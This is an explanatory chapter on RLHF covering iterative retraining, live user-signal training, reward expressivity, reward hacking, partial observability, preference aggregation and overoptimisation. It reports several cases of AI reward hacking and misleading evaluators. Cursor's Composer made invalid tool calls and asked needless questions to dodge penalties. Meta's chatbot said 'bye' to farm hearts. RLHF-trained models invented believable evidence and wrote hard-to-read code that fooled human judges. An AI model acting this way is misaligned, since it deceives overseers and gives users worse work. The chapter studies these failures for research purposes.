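Anthropic retrained its reward models with new feedback about once a week, as *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes. In each round, the researchers trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its replies. They added these comparisons to the existing ones and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture, instead of continuing from the previous versions.

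The researchers wanted more examples of good replies because the reward models were least reliable at high scores. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, so to keep the new data from narrowing, they deployed several versions of the policy at once, from different rounds and different points in training.

People's choices became harder to predict as the replies improved. The final reward model agreed with those choices 74% of the time on replies from the original models, 70% on an intermediate set in which a reward model had picked the best of several candidate replies, and 67% on replies from the newest policies.

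The best evidence for the weekly cycle comes from a controlled experiment with two policies. One was trained using about 44,000 comparisons of replies from the original models. The other used the same number of comparisons, split evenly between the original, intermediate and newest data. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so fresh data helped even without increasing the total. The experiment covered only helpfulness. In the wider project, crowdworkers' ratings of the policies still didn't match the reward models' predictions.

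Meta used a similar weekly schedule for its Llama 2 models, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The company started with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the training mixture throughout.

### Iterative Policy Optimization

Weekly comparisons of single replies can keep a reward model current, but they don't show how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. Jiang and colleagues use the batch cycle to learn this from logs. Their method, Iterative Policy Optimization (IterPO), repeats these steps:

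1. Deploy the current policy $\pi$ and log complete conversations with their outcomes.
2. For each logged reply, calculate the return that followed it.
3. Train a model to predict that return from the conversation up to and including the reply. This model estimates $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the return to expect if the policy gives reply $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as usual.
4. Have the policy write several candidate replies at points in the logged conversations, score them with this model, and train the policy with ordinary single-reply GRPO.
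5. Deploy the new policy and start again.

From many forum conversations, the model can learn that those opening with a question tend to end better than those opening with a guess. It can then score eight possible openings without eight users to answer them, which gives GRPO a group of scored replies even though each real user supplied only one conversation.

The returns come from the policy the company has just deployed, so fitting the forecast requires no importance ratios. Step 3 is also ordinary supervised training, which is simpler than ArCHer's method of training value models partly on their own forecasts.

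### What the improvement theorem promises

Jiang and colleagues prove that a new policy $\pi'$ is at least as good as the old one if it improves each reply according to the old policy's forecast. If

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid s)}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big]$$

in every state $s$, then $V^{\pi'}(s_0) \ge V^\pi(s_0)$ for every opening state $s_0$, where $V$ is the expected return.

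To see why, suppose the new policy writes only the first reply and the old policy finishes the conversation. By assumption, the expected return doesn't fall. The assumption also holds in the state the conversation has then reached, so the expected return doesn't fall if the new policy writes the second reply too. Repeating this step replaces every reply without lowering the expected return.

The theorem assumes that $Q^\pi$ is exact and that the new policy does at least as well in every state, not just on average. It also assumes that users go on responding to the same text in the same way. Real forecasts have errors, so Jiang and colleagues prove a second version. Suppose the forecast is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, and the new policy's expected score in state $s$ falls short of the best possible by at most $\delta_s$. Without a KL penalty, which their experiments omitted, the result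 is

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) \ge -\frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta_s] + 2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where the average of $\delta_s$ is over the states that the new policy reaches. The right-hand side is never positive, so this version limits the possible damage but does not guarantee an improvement. With $\gamma = 0.9$, perfect optimisation and forecasts within 0.02 of the truth, the return could still fall by 0.4. That is a worst case, with the largest error at every turn of an endless conversation, and real losses should usually be much smaller.

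Forecasts will probably be least accurate for replies that the old policy rarely produced, because the log contains few examples of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting more varied replies by randomly changing the assistant's instructions on tone, length or emoji. But those replies would come from a different policy, so the forecasts would need importance weights or a similar correction.

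### Six negotiation games

Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation tasks. The same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model initially played both sides, and training changed only one of them. In each of four rounds, the two sides held 400 conversations, four in each of 100 scenarios. Like a real user, the untrained partner helped produce the logs but took no part in the training step. The only reward came at the end of each conversation and depended on the deal, with a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$ per turn and zero for no deal.

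The table shows the average discounted return on 100 new scenarios per task. The short-sighted version of IterPO sets $\gamma$ to 0, so its forecast includes only the current turn's reward. For KTO, a method that learns from good and bad examples, every reply counted as good if the conversation ended in a deal and as bad otherwise.

| Task | Before training | Short-sighted version | KTO | IterPO |
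|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item (Craigslist) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies (CaSiNo) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Agreeing a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

IterPO had the highest average on five of the six tasks. On the Craigslist task, the short-sighted version nearly matched it, perhaps because the parties had only a price to settle and a good offer could close the deal at once. KTO clearly beat IterPO on CaSiNo. Even in the last round, only about 76% of IterPO's CaSiNo conversations ended in a deal, the lowest rate of the six tasks. KTO may have done better because it trains directly on whether there was a deal.

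Some of IterPO's gains came from settling sooner, since discounting makes later deals worth less. The deals themselves also improved on all six tasks. When dividing books, hats and balls, for example, the trained policy more often used what its partner had revealed and traded items it valued less for items it valued more.

More training rounds did not always help. The table reports results from each method's best round. On the joint project, IterPO scored 0.65 after its best round but 0.51 after its final one, hardly better than before training. A company using the method should therefore keep earlier versions of the model in case it needs to return to one.

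A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave mixed results. IterPO won by a wide margin on the job offer and joint project tasks, tied with KTO on two others, and scored 0.06 on CaSiNo, compared with KTO's 0.23.

The experiments support using the method with simulated partners whose behaviour never changes, but the forum's users may learn to phrase questions differently as the assistant changes. The forum would also need eight weeks to collect 400 verdicts from its moderator, so it would have to use an outcome it can observe more often, such as whether the user came back with the same problem.

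### Training on live user signals

Some companies shorten the wait for feedback by using their customers' reactions as the reward. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes training the model on whether people accept its suggestions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues extend the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues trained a chatbot to earn more of the heart reactions users can attach to messages, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025).

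| System | Signal | Time between updates | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Suggestions accepted or rejected | 1.5 to 2 hours | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate |
| Cursor Composer | Users' responses to its work | As little as 5 hours | Edits kept +2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups −3.13%, response time −10.3% |
| Meta AI | Heart reactions | No regular interval given; one training run took 1 to 2 days | Hearts +9.7% or +28%, depending on their weight in training |

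All these figures come from the developers themselves. Cursor gives no margins of error for either model.

Jain illustrates Tab's reward with a simplified version, which gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so the policy should make one only when $p$ is above 25%. Consistent with this, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01 times the earlier number).

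Cursor's short intervals keep the data close to the current policy. Jackson and colleagues say that even fresh feedback is noisy enough to require large batches, and that using older data would make training harder still. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so it can fill a large batch in hours.

Meta's signal is much rarer, since users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, so Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the chance of a heart. They tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates of hearts those versions had received. They then trained the policy on this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

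In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised their number by 9.7%, or roughly 100 per million messages. A larger weight raised it by 28%, or roughly 280 per million. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 19%. The reward model's helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one.

Users often give a heart when a conversation ends warmly, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. With the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said it turn after turn to people who had not finished talking. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts are therefore a poor substitute for the moderator's verdict. Similar feedback, in the form of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI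 withdrew in 2025.

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures. The same problem could arise on the forum if it discarded unread conversations and the assistant could influence which ones the moderator read.

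Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Frequent updates can spread such a habit to users within hours, but they also let the company correct it quickly.

Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as the model takes on longer tasks, because people will judge finished work. Cursor would then face more of the forum's difficulties, with fewer judgments, longer delays and more steps to divide the credit among.

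## Can a reward express what the evaluator wants?

Better methods or more data could in principle fix noisy verdicts, misplaced credit and stale feedback. But even if the company recorded every verdict correctly, had as many verdicts as it wanted, and always found the policy with the highest expected reward, that policy could still behave in ways its evaluators don't want.

### A task that no Markov reward can state

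A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked which tasks such a reward can express. They considered three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of whole episodes. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

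A small dialogue shows why. The forum's assistant may address French users with the informal "tu" or the formal "vous". The company accepts either, as long as the assistant doesn't switch halfway. A conversation has two replies, and the user's second message is the same whichever form the assistant chose. The AI critic scores each reply from the turn number and the user's latest message, without seeing what the assistant wrote before. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the rewards for "tu" at the first and second turn, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the rewards for "vous". With $\gamma = 1$,

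$$(a_1 + a_2) + (b_1 + b_2) = (a_1 + b_2) + (b_1 + a_2)$$

The left side adds the returns of the two consistent policies, and the right side adds the returns of the two that switch. The totals are equal whatever the four rewards are, so the consistent policies can't both score higher than the switching ones.

Abel and colleagues found such tasks under nearly every setting they tried when they drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examined an environment with two states, two actions and therefore four deterministic policies. Only 12 of the 24 ways to rank those policies from worst to best matched any reward function.

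One solution is to let the reward depend on the history. If the critic sees both replies and gives −1 for a switch, the consistent policies earn 0 and the others earn −1. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out more generally that these limits apply to rewards that are Markov in the environment's own state space. The turn-level state described earlier contains the full conversation, so the theorem is mainly a reason to avoid critics that score replies in isolation.

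Abel and colleagues left out history-based rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. Choosing between two forms of address at each of 20 turns gives more than a million combinations. But a reward model can generalise from a sample of them, so the number of histories makes these rewards harder to learn without limiting what they can express.

Another solution is to keep several Markov rewards separate. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), several rewards can always characterise a set of deterministic policies together. In the French example, one reward could give 1 for "tu" at the first turn and −1 for "tu" at the second, and another could do the reverse. A consistent policy scores 0 on both, while a switching policy scores −1 on one of them, so the company can require at least 0 on each. Adding the two rewards together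 would make consistent and switching policies indistinguishable, because all four policies would then score 0.

Even a reward for the whole conversation can't express every wish. Suppose the assistant writes short stories about doctors, and the company wants half of the doctors to be women. If the policy writes about a woman with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$p\,R_{\text{woman}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{man}}$$

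This is a straight line in $p$, so it is either flat or highest at 0 or 1, and no reward for single stories can make one half the unique best choice. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention gender balance as a preference of this kind, about the distribution of outputs rather than any single output. They think reinforcement learning methods that aim for a target distribution can handle it.

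### When a higher proxy reward means a lower true one

Usually the company can state only a stand-in for what it wants, a proxy. Every learned reward model is one. Skalse and colleagues asked when a developer can raise a proxy without any risk of lowering the true reward. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

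$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may assign equal values to two policies whose true values differ, but it may never reverse their order.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic (true reward 1) than for cleaning the other two rooms (true reward 2). A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot's choices are deterministic, because no set of clean rooms then has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another set.

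This second proxy can rank robots in the wrong order when their behavior is random. A robot that always cleans only the attic gets 1 from the proxy, and its true return is also 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic half of the time, gets only 0.5 from the proxy, although its true return is 1.5.

Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, this holds only if the two functions rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same return. Expected return is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. If a policy can change these frequencies slightly in every direction, some change will raise one return and lower the other, unless both returns rise in the same direction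 or one is constant. A language model ordinarily gives every token some probability, so it is the kind of policy the theorem covers.

The result still holds even if we consider only policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It also holds under a limit on the KL divergence from the starting model, because small changes in every direction remain possible, but the limit can reduce how much true reward is lost.

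If the set of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that doesn't merely copy the true ranking. This applies to a company that only wants to choose between ten saved versions of its assistant. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the company's own reward model is such a proxy, but the moderator can check its ranking of ten versions directly.

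The main objection to this definition of hackability is that it is too strict, because a hackable proxy isn't certain to fail. Skalse and colleagues largely concede this. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never visit either policy. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true one, but training is unlikely to find some of these, such as a policy that solves climate change when the robot is being trained to wash dishes.

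*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a more practical standard, which Laidlaw and colleagues defined in 2024. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward on a reference policy's behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. If the reference policy is the starting model, with a true return of 0.5, and the proxy's best policy reaches 0.6, the proxy meets the standard, even if another policy could have reached 0.9. The 2025 paper proposes a method for repairing proxies with feedback and proves, under its assumptions, that the repaired proxies meet this standard. This guarantee is much weaker than unhackability, but closer to what a company needs to know before it replaces one version of a model with the next.

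Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. The validation has to use something other than that reward, such as new verdicts.

### An evaluator who sees only the log

A moderator can report her opinion perfectly and still be wrong about what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, modelled an evaluator who sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, and not the full sequence of events $s$. She forms a belief $B(s' \mid o)$ about which events $s'$ could have produced it, and judges by the average return under that belief. When each sequence of events always produces the same observation $o(s)$, standard RLHF learns

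$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

where $G$ is the true return. Training then favours whatever looks best to her.

Suppose the forum's assistant can run a repair on the user's computer that succeeds half the time. A success is worth 1 and leaves an empty log. A failure with an error message is worth 0. If the assistant suppresses error messages, a failure also leaves an empty log and is worth −0.5, because the user finds out too late. The moderator reads only the log. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so she values an empty log at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7.

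| Policy | True average return | Average return in the moderator's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Shows error messages | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Suppresses error messages | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Training on her verdicts selects the worse policy, however many she gives.

Training stops favouring suppression only if the evaluator thinks more than two thirds of empty logs hide a failure. If she thought half did, which is exactly right for the policy that suppresses errors, she would value an empty log at 0.25, still more than the 0 she gives an error message. Telling her which policy wrote each log would also solve the problem. She would then value an empty log at 1 if it came from the honest policy and 0.25 if it came from the other, and the averages would match the true returns of 0.50 and 0.25. Lang and colleagues prove this for an ideal reasoner who knows the policy and its environment exactly, but they call that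 assumption unrealistic.

They call the failure in the table deceptive inflation. The evaluator overestimates the policy's results by more than it overestimates a reference policy's, and the policy gains approval. The opposite failure, overjustification, occurs when a policy corrects an underestimate in a way that lowers its true return. Suppose the assistant can't suppress errors, but the moderator still values an empty log at 0.7. The assistant can attach a long report that proves success but wastes user time worth 0.1. Its apparent return rises from 0.35 to 0.45, while its true return falls from 0.50 to 0.45.

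Lang and colleagues compare a policy that gets the most approval but is not truly the best with a truly best policy that does not get the most approval. They prove that the first must show at least one of these two failures relative to the second. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. The result also applies to DPO. The proof does not require a human evaluator, so an AI critic that reads only the log has the same problem.

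If the training program knew the moderator's beliefs, it could try to correct for what she can't see by looking for true returns that explain her choices, but more than one set of returns can fit. In the example, she gives an empty log 0.7, which fits a value of 1 for success and −0.5 for a hidden failure. A value of 0.5 for success and 1.5 for a hidden failure fits equally well, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 is also 0.7, but under those values the best policy would suppress errors. Her choices would be the same under both pairs of values, because she sees the same empty log after a success and after a hidden failure.

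In toy versions of such tasks with a simulated evaluator, Lang and colleagues found that accounting for the evaluator's beliefs produced the best policy in three of four settings, while standard RLHF produced it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck. Real moderators' beliefs are also unknown and vary between people, so giving the moderator more information is a more promising approach. The company could record error messages in a place the assistant can't change, or have a program test whether the repair worked. If full checks are expensive, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few of them with many cheaper, partial ones.

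### Evaluators who want different things

Fully informed moderators may still disagree because they value different things. A single Bradley-Terry reward model combines their conflicting preferences into one score for each reply. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how it does this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call anything that affects the choices but isn't given to the reward model "hidden context", such as who the evaluator was.

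In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its customers come from richer families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for low-income students. Suppose they make up 80% of evaluators and value an answer that omits the grant at 1 and an answer that mentions it at 0.9, while the other 20% value these answers at 0 and 1. Mentioning the grant is better on average, at 0.92 against 0.80. But 80% of choices favour omitting it, so the reward model scores the answer without the grant about 1.39 higher.

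With more than two replies, the outcome isn't simply majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if evaluators compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank replies by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a reply wins against the others. Borda count is an old voting rule with known defects. Let 60% of evaluators rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

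| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although A beats each of the others head to head. If the company removes C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. The reward for A and B therefore depends on which other replies the company included. Xing's example of uneven attention produced a similar reversal, but here every evaluator has noticed everything.

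Evaluators can also gain by misreporting their rankings. If A's supporters claim to rank the replies A, C, B, B's count falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the usual method does learn to rank replies by average value when disagreement acts like the same random noise on every reply. When people disagree much more about some replies than others, no algorithm can always recover the average values from comparisons alone. Numerical ratings can recover them if people use the scale in the same way, but an average gives great weight to whoever feels most strongly. The analogy with voting is also loose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's argument that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless replies and changes as the data come in.

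One alternative is distributional preference learning, which keeps the disagreement visible by giving each reply a range of possible scores, described by a mean and a standard deviation, for instance. The developer can then score a reply by the bottom of its range. A divisive reply with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has 1% of its scores below −1.33. For a less divisive reply with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, that cutoff is 0.03, so the less divisive reply gets the higher score.

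Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot replies, where some evaluators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one when the prompt was a "jailbreak", designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. They also measured how often it agreed with people about which harmless reply was more helpful.

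| Reward model | Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Estimating a range of scores for each reply helped only when the developers used the lower end of the range as the reply's score. This roughly halved the preference for harmful replies compared with the standard model, but reduced agreement on helpfulness by two points. The test covered only reward models, not chatbots trained on them. Using the lower end also gives a dissatisfied minority something close to a veto, which suits safety better than matters of taste.

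Community Notes resolves disagreement by another rule, rewarding notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. A third approach gives up the single score and learns what each person prefers. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied how to do this when an AI model predicts most people's choices and the company can afford real answers for only some comparisons. They first measure how accurately the training data represent person $i$, as a number $U_i$ of at most 1. The value of another real answer from that person is then roughly

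$$\text{expected gain in accuracy} \times w_i \times (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

where $w_i$ is the priority that the company assigns to the person, and a low $\rho$ favours people whom the data represent badly. With their setting of $\rho = -5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the same gain counts about 2.5 times as much for someone at 0.7 as for someone at 0.9.

Policies trained only on AI predictions were worse at predicting preferences than policies trained only on correct labels. With real answers for 20% of comparisons, this method closed 75% to 86% of that gap. The training runs used synthetic profiles instead of people, so it is unclear how well the method would work with a real population.

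Personal rewards suit questions of style, where each user can have a different answer. They don't settle what the assistant should do when one user's request harms someone else. The company needs a common rule for those cases. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every objective for learning from preferences already contains such a rule, whether or not anyone chose it.

### Which of these limits could better RLHF remove?

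Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could solve within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would need a method other than RLHF. They describe the boundary as soft. The table shows how they classify the problems relevant to this question.

| Difficulty | Classification | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators see only part of what happened | Tractable | Developers can show them everything the policy observed |
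| People can't judge difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Human abilities are limited |
| A policy can mislead evaluators | Fundamental | Nobody can remove human fallibility completely |
| Optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Fundamental | It remains possible whenever the reward model is imperfect |
| A reward function can't easily represent one person's values | Fundamental, but marginal | Better models help, but can't capture every context |
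| One reward function can't represent a diverse society | Fundamental | This limits AI alignment in general, not only RLHF |

The first row seems too optimistic for the forum. If the moderator saw everything the assistant observed, she would see a suppressed error message, but she wouldn't see a user lose data a week later, because the assistant never observed that either. More information also helps only if she can use it. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

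A "fundamental" difficulty may still be manageable in practice. A script outside RLHF could check whether the program opens after a repair, which the moderator couldn't tell from an empty log. The 2025 and 2026 proposals above also loosen the requirements instead of meeting them. The repaired proxy only has to beat a reference policy, and Ding and colleagues' policies don't have to satisfy everyone with the same reply.

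## What happens when the policy is optimised against the evaluator's score?

Training against an evaluator's score usually improves the replies at first. If training continues long enough, the score may keep rising while the replies stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any imperfect reward allows this in principle.

### A model in place of the true reward

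Measuring overoptimisation takes many judgements, because someone has to check the policy's true quality repeatedly during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of people. They treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

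They optimised the policy with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ replies and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far the policy had moved from the starting model, they used the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. The gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

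The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The starting policy scores 0 on average.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ for a policy trained with PPO. Its gold score peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20, then falls to 1.3 at 64 and 0 at 148. The proxy score typically keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score would miss the decline.

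Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the gold score up to $n = 60{,}000$. The PPO formula cannot be correct very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite.

Noise in the proxy explains part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores, because selecting replies with high scores favours those whose scores are too high by chance. If quality and noise vary equally, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better in quality. This noise slows progress but doesn't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer replies were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

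Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves bent down less. More comparisons also helped, and with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies hardly did better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from training but did not overoptimise more. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, behave similarly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to their results, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

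Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons. They model optimisation as picking a good reply from a large pool whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain over the starting policy is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

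where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of the pool that suits a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit. Extra data also raises it slowly. If the gain grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases it by only about a quarter.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the simplified law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The optimisation methods were best-of-n sampling and reweighting replies, so the law still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning.

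### KL penalties, fresh verdicts and several reward models

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. The penalty made the policy settle closer to it, much as stopping training early would have. In the example above, the gold score at a KL divergence of 20 is 1.8, whether a penalty holds the policy there or training stops there without one. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

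With either method, the developer still has to find the peak, for instance by having the moderator compare saved versions of the assistant.

A policy that stays close to fluent language can still learn unwanted behaviour. In an experiment by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write such text fluently. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only when it had finished, so they suggested a mechanism that lets any labeller stop training.

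Fresh verdicts attack the cause of the decline by teaching the reward model about the policy's new replies. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the gold score rises by

$$\beta d \log k$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and a total distance of 8, a single reward model gives a gold score of 1.3, while four used in succession, each for a distance of 2, give 5.8. This calculation assumes that every new reward model restores the original curve, and Gao and colleagues expect that assumption to fail when the stages become too short. The best measured evidence is Anthropic's 2022 experiment, where a partly fresh set of comparisons worked better than an old set of the same size.

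Using several reward models helps when they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a set-up similar to that of Gao and colleagues. It gave each reply the lowest score from several reward models, or subtracted a penalty when the models' scores differed. This practically eliminated overoptimisation with best-of-n sampling and reduced it with PPO. However, if all the models overrate long replies, neither method will correct the error.

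### Wrong answers that people accept

A gold model's scores are correct by definition, so experiments that use one leave out the evaluator's own mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes those mistakes more common.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained the models with PPO and recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge replies from before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each reply and the students had ten, with bonuses for correct judgements. They did not know whether a reply came from before or after training.

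The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards, one based on general human preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The table shows the change in how often people judged replies correct and how often they accepted wrong ones.

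| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong replies accepted before | Wrong replies accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct replies hardly rose in any of the three cases, so the higher approval mostly did not reflect greater accuracy. A company that measured progress by asking the same people would still have reported a success.

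The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests people thought of. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, so laziness doesn't explain the results.

When the researchers rewarded models for true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But rewarding true correctness requires an answer key, which the forum doesn't have for most conversations.

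Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained by ordinary RLHF.

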